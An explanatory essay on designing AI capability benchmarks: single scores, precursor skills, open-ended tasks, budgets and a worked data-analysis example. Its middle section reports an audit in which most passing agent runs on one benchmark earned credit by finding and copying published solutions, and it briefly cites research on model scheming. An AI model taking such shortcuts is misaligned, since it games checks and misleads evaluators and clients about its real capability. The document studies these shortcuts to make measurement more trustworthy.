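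The difference between a deep and a contingent world matters most for tasks that developers haven't trained models to do. A high ECI also predicts success on these tasks in a deep world, but it may not in a contingent one, where a regulator couldn't use the index to estimate a dangerous capability that no developer had worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that hasn't leaked into training data, but outsiders seldom know what models saw in training.

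Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, but they chose one for simplicity. Their predictions fit most benchmarks well, but Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The overall score could therefore mislead both a company choosing a model to repair software and a company choosing one to read maps.

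Time horizons vary even more between kinds of work. METR (2026) found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. Even within one field, length is a poor guide to which tasks an agent will complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance of completing each task of that length.

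Training can also improve one ability at the expense of another. Hardy and colleagues found that, after accounting for the general factor, models set up to follow instructions scored much higher than other models on an instruction-following benchmark but lower on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The models also differ in other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that the training caused both differences.

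A method can sort thousands of models into broad groups well and still be poor at identifying the best ones. In the same study, Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's score. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

### When one score is enough

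Zhu's results can be used to estimate how reliably a single score ranks two models. When Zhu predicted a hidden professional or agent benchmark from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.474 standard deviations, or about 7 points if scores on that benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors for two models are independent and roughly normal, the model with the higher predicted score will do better more than 99% of the time when the predictions are 30 points apart, but only 62% of the time when they are 3 points apart.

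One score is enough for comparing models from different years, estimating the pace of progress, or deciding which of a hundred models deserve closer testing, because the differences in capability are large and errors on particular benchmarks matter little. Researchers also need such a score to check whether a precursor test predicts anything beyond general capability.

A single score is a poor guide for a buyer choosing between two current leaders for a particular job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the ECI, but they may differ considerably on the buyer's own tasks. Weights matter most in such cases, as they did for the models with different strengths in recall and planning.

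Using a single score to rule out a danger is also unsafe. A model with a modest overall score could be unusually good at cyberattacks, and the FAQ's warning about specialized models applies here. Apollo Research's scheming results suggest that a capability score can't establish how a model tends to behave either, so a developer has to test for deception separately.

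## Combining the three principles in one benchmark

A designer who wants precursor tests, open-ended tasks and separate results in one benchmark has to pay for all three from the same budget. Published guidance supports each idea to some extent but offers little help in dividing the money.

### What published guidance supports

*ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centered design, a method from educational testing, and treats a benchmark as a way of gathering evidence about a capability. The designer first decides who will use the results and for what purpose, then makes five sets of choices: which capabilities to measure, what items to write, under what conditions systems attempt them, which items to use, and how to turn responses into scores. The designer has to describe each choice, justify it and support the justification with evidence.

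A designer who follows this method can measure intermediate capabilities, but has to explain how they contribute to the final one. SuperGLUE, a 2019 collection of language tests, includes a test of "causal reasoning" to help measure general language understanding, but its designers neither defined causal reasoning nor explained the connection. A designer who averages scores has to justify that too. In the three benchmarks that Liu and colleagues examined, designers who explained their scoring mostly pointed to earlier practice.

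*Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is the work of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to measure the components of a capability separately, or at least to prevent them from distorting the main score. If a test measures something only related to the capability of interest, evaluators should build evidence for the relationship, as anyone proposing a precursor test must. The document also says that average accuracy is not enough on its own. It covers open-ended answers, but warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favor whatever a machine can easily score. It is written for people who use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build new ones. It also leaves out tests of agents and open-world evaluations.

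In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) argues that tasks for testing agents should have real business value, come from experts in the field, and be hard enough to challenge leading systems. The benchmark should also produce diagnostic results as well as a mean. The business value requirement is hard for many precursor items to meet, because no client would pay for the answer to a two-minute question about matching tables. Designers can partly meet this requirement by taking such items from steps in real projects.

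| Guidance | Precursor capabilities | Open-ended tasks | Disaggregated results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Support, if the designer justifies the link | No specific advice | Averages need a reason, but no breakdown is required |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Support for measuring components separately | Support, with a warning about automatic grading | Support |
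| Steunebrink | Resistance to items without business value | Support, with rubrics | Strong support |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the evidence their guidance calls for could be expensive, and that designers might treat their 20 questions as a form to fill in.

### Making the capability necessary for success

A benchmark with good tasks and a sensible scoring formula can still produce misleading scores if agents can earn them in unintended ways. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore assess four parts of a benchmark together and call these parts its *protocol*.

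| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Environment | The files, tools and systems that the agent can use or change |
| Information flow | What the agent can learn, including feedback on its attempts |
| Scoring | The rule that gives credit |
| Verification | Evidence that the agent earned the credit in the intended way |

A score supports a claim about a capability only if an agent needs that capability to get that score. A precursor is defined in a similar way, as something an agent needs in order to have the capability.

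One of their test cases involved working out which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects, so a method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The column order revealed much of the answer, a flaw that checking the questions, stored answers and scoring formula could miss.

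Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. They counted a score as misleading only with evidence that a shortcut was available and that the resulting work received undeserved credit, so reading a hidden file without using it didn't count. On Frontier Science, 331 of the 494 passing runs (67.0%) were misleading, mostly because the agent found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. In a comparison on the same tasks, removing access to the sources lowered the score by 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1.

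The model judge used in the audit found only 29 of 38 known cases of copying on Frontier Science, so the true share may be higher. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 12 genuine solutions. For five of the other benchmarks, Shao and colleagues examined runs that already looked suspicious, so those results don't show how common shortcuts are.

Realistic settings make this problem worse, because each file, search tool or source of feedback that makes a task more like real work may also give the agent a way around the task. Designers need to check the protocol again whenever the tasks, software or agents change, because a stronger agent may find a shortcut that earlier ones missed.

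### A worked design: the claim and the precursors

Suppose a designer wants to test agents that carry out data-analysis projects for clients. One imaginary client is a grocery delivery company whose customers are ordering less often. The designer starts by writing down the claim that a high score should support:

Given a client's files and a plain-language request, the agent can work without human help to produce an analysis with correct figures and a recommendation that follows from them.

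The results are meant to help companies choose an agent and developers decide what to improve. The claim doesn't cover collecting new data or maintaining a relationship with a client, so even a perfect score would be no evidence that an agent can do either.

The designer then chooses four precursors: combining tables correctly, noticing faulty data, choosing a comparison that answers the question, and finding errors in a finished analysis. Writing simple code is also necessary, but every leading model can do it. Knowledge of the grocery business isn't necessary, because an agent can look up what it needs.

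Whether a skill is necessary depends partly on the tasks. An agent doesn't need to notice faulty data if the client's files are clean, so the designer has to include files with realistic faults. If agents complete many full tasks despite failing on a supposed precursor, the designer has reason to revise the list of precursors or the items that test them.

Each precursor gets 500 short items with exact answers. One item gives the agent a table of five orders worth $200 in total and a table of customers. The customer table lists one customer twice by mistake, and this customer's orders are worth $60. If the agent joins the two tables without checking for duplicates, it counts those orders twice and reports sales of $260.

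The designer could instead pick the short items that best predict scores on full projects, as PACE does, but a developer couldn't tell from the results which skill to improve.

### Tasks with checkpoints

The 400 medium tasks each take a person a few hours and are divided equally among four kinds of work: explaining a change, forecasting, comparing groups, and estimating the effect of a decision. *Screen2Bench* (2026), a method for building computer-use benchmarks, recommends phrasing a task as a supervisor would. The request names the job but doesn't give the answer or list the steps.

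In one task, the client asks how much a higher delivery fee reduced repeat orders. The fee rose in some cities but not in others.

| | Repeat orders before | Repeat orders after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the higher fee | 40% | 31% | −9 points |
| Other cities | 46% | 43% | −3 points |

If the cities would otherwise have followed the same trend, the fee reduced repeat orders by 6 percentage points. A careless agent might compare only the "after" figures and report a 12-point reduction.

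The request is for a cleaned table, the four rates, an estimate and a short memo, so every good solution must include all the results that the benchmark checks.

| Checkpoint | Check | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned table | Every order appears once, with the right values | 0.2 |
| Repeat-order rates | All four match the stored figures | 0.3 |
| Effect of the fee | The estimate is a reduction of 5 to 7 points | 0.3 |
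| Memo | A model judge confirms that it gives the right conclusion | 0.2 |

The careless agent scores 0.5. If the designer had given the table 0.3 and the rates 0.4, the same wrong answer would have scored 0.7, so the designer should calculate what the most likely mistake would score before setting the weights. The benchmark reports full completion alongside partial scores because a client who acted on the 12-point figure could make an expensive mistake.

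A program can make most of these checks. In *M4Bench* (2026), agents derive clinical data from hospital records. The benchmark checks whether the output has the required rows and columns and how many values match. It also uses the agent's level of access to test whether the answer files are out of reach.

The designer can prevent other shortcuts by inventing the client companies, so that nobody has published the answers, and by shuffling the rows and columns. The designer should also test the scoring program with an empty file and several answers known to be wrong. On one benchmark in the audit by Shao and colleagues, an empty submission received full marks.

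### Open-ended projects

In the ten long projects, the agent gets a vague request to find out why customers are ordering less often and recommend what to do. It has to decide which questions to investigate, and experts could accept several different reports.

Five projects use simulated companies with known causes planted in the data. The other five use real companies' data, with permission. Experts can check the conclusions more easily in the simulated projects, but the real ones may contain complications the designer wouldn't think to invent.

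Two experts grade each report without knowing which agent wrote it. They mark the accuracy of the figures as pass or fail, then give separate grades for the choice of questions, the handling of the data, the reasoning and the recommendation. Each project has a budget of $1,000, with $400 for running the agent and $600 for the experts, who each work three hours at $100 an hour.

The rubric also needs testing, because a confident report with the wrong explanation may score higher than a cautious one with the right explanation. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI scientists in simulated laboratories, checked its scoring by having a model compare 126 runs with the hidden truth without seeing the scores. The model classified 43 reports as correct and 69 as plausible but wrong. On 19 of the 21 tasks with both kinds of report, every correct report had scored higher than every wrong one. The designer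 of the data-analysis benchmark could write one report of each kind for every simulated project and revise the rubric until the correct reports score higher.

### What $20,000 buys

The illustrative budget pays for one agent to attempt every item once.

| Part | Cost | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 short items at $1 | $2,000 | Which of the four skills are weak, to within about 4 points each | Whether the agent can complete a project |
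| 400 medium tasks at $20 | $8,000 | The completion rate, to within about 5 points, and where the agent goes wrong | Small differences between kinds of work, or how the agent handles vague requests |
| Ten long projects at $1,000 | $10,000 | Whether the agent can do such a project at all, and how it fails | How reliable it is, or which of two similar agents is better |

Even ten successes in ten projects would be compatible with a true success rate of 74%. Half of the money goes to the long projects because only they test the whole claim.

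Writing the tasks costs extra. If each medium task took 9 to 18 hours of expert work, as tasks did for KNOWS, 400 would take 3,600 to 7,200 hours. The designer can save time by basing several tasks on the same files, or by generating short items from templates. However, an agent that fails one version of an item will often fail the others too, so they provide less information than unrelated items. If there are n items in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of items is roughly

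n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 500 items come from 50 templates and results on items from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is only about 135, and the margin of error for one skill grows from 4 points to 8. Writing more templates would therefore help more than generating more versions of each one.

Tuning the agent's instructions can also use up tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of items for tuning and the rest for the final result. Setting aside 70% of the 400 medium tasks for tuning would leave 120 and widen the margin of error to about 9 points. Supplying 20 separate practice tasks would keep all 400 for the final test.

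### The results table

The designer drafts the results table before testing any agents, which makes it harder to choose groups later that make the results look better. The table below shows made-up results for two agents.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Combining tables | 94% | 91% |
| Noticing faulty data | 71% | 78% |
| Choosing a comparison | 62% | 66% |
| Finding errors in an analysis | 48% | 63% |
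| Medium tasks fully completed | 43% | 47% |
| Average partial score on medium tasks | 71% | 70% |
| Long projects with correct figures | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Average cost of a medium task | $17 | $20 |

The published version would add margins of error, completion rates for the four kinds of work, and the experts' grades for every project.

Agent B is probably better at finding errors, since the margin of error on its 15-point lead would be about 12 points even with an effective sample of 135 items. Its four-point lead on medium tasks is too small to be convincing, and so is its lead on the long projects. But results from one part of the benchmark can help explain results from another. If the logs of A's long projects show that it often delivered reports whose totals contradicted its own tables, a weaker ability to find errors would be a likely explanation. A's developer could test this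 by adding a final checking step and repeating 100 of the medium tasks for about $2,000.

The table should also identify the model and the software around it. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that coding benchmarks combine the model, its software and the environment in one score, so developers can't tell which part to improve. Testing A's model in B's software on a sample of tasks would help separate the model's effect from the software's. Costs are easy to leave out. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, found that none of eight well-known papers on agent benchmarks disclosed the cost of running the models.

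### Where the principles conflict

Ten open-ended projects are too few to divide by skill, because four kinds of project would leave only two or three in each group. Grading every project on several criteria is more practical, because all ten then contribute to each score. *AI Consilium* (2026) does this for medical second opinions, using eight criteria that include reasoning, the management plan and safety. It also scores the opinion before and after a simulated discussion among specialists, to find out what the discussion improves. Ten projects still give imprecise scores, and one bad decision can lower several grades. The designer should use these scores to find possible weaknesses, then write medium tasks to test for them.

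Precursor items create a different problem because developers can easily train on them. The blogger shash42 advises designers in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* to consider every way of maximizing a score, since developers will eventually find the simplest. Generating a million practice items about duplicate customers would be much easier than improving an agent's judgment on whole projects. The designer can publish a few examples, keep the rest private and replace the templates regularly. Leaving precursor scores out of any headline number also gives developers less reason to raise them.

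If an agent's precursor scores rise by 20 points and its completion rate stays the same, the developer may have trained it on similar items, or another skill may be holding it back. New items that test the same skill in an unfamiliar form would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent does badly on them, its improvement was probably narrow.

Finer reporting needs more items, and the cost rises quickly. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, exactly one of them succeeds on a share d of the tasks, and their completion rates differ by g. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, the benchmark needs about

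n = 7.84 × (d − g²) / g²

tasks. If d is 0.30, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 230 tasks, so 400 are enough for the overall comparison. But 100 tasks of one kind can reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points. Detecting a 5-point difference within each of the four kinds would take about 3,700 tasks and cost $75,000 per agent.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends leaving a comparison unresolved when the sample is too small. The designer can therefore report scores and margins of error for all four kinds of work, but rank agents on a given kind only when the difference between their scores is large enough. Results by difficulty go in a separate breakdown, because splitting each kind of work by difficulty would leave some groups with about 30 tasks. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) suggests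 planning the spread of difficulty from the start.

Careful selection can reduce the number of items needed in later tests. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) presents a method for selecting a small share of items while trying to preserve a model's separate scores and weaknesses. With 10% of the items, the method found the weakest areas better than the alternatives did on all eight benchmarks tested, but with 1% it was best on only one. A developer could use a selected tenth of the short items for frequent checks and run the full set before publishing results.

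Realism also makes a test harder to repeat, because the live web changes between tests. Based on its audit of agent benchmarks, UIUC Kang Lab recommends using frozen copies of websites. The designer can use them for all the medium tasks and the simulated projects, so that results from different months are comparable. The five projects with real companies can use the live web, with a date on each result and no ranking across dates. If agents do much better with frozen pages than with live ones, the main completion rate probably overstates what they can do for a client.

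### When a plain pass rate is better

A company doesn't need the full design if it only wants to know how often an agent gets one kind of work right. Suppose the grocery company produces thousands of similar sales reports each year, a program can check them, and a partly correct report is useless. The company could draw 1,000 reports at random from its own records and spend the whole $20,000 on those. The pass rate would estimate the agent's success rate on the company's actual work to within about 3 percentage points. A plain average is easy to justify here because each report matters equally to the company.

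Precursor scores wouldn't change the company's decision, since it can't retrain the agent, and a breakdown would matter only if some errors were much worse than others. A pass rate is also a sensible first test when the budget is small. With $2,000, the designer could run 100 medium tasks and detect a large difference between two agents. If the designer split the money three ways, 40 medium tasks and 1,000 short items would leave enough for only a fifth of one long project.

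The pass rate is a poor choice if every agent scores close to zero, because it can't show which one is improving. It also hides rare but serious failures. An agent that produces 98% of reports correctly but sends confidential customer data to the wrong person in the other 2% would have an excellent pass rate, so the company should count such failures separately.
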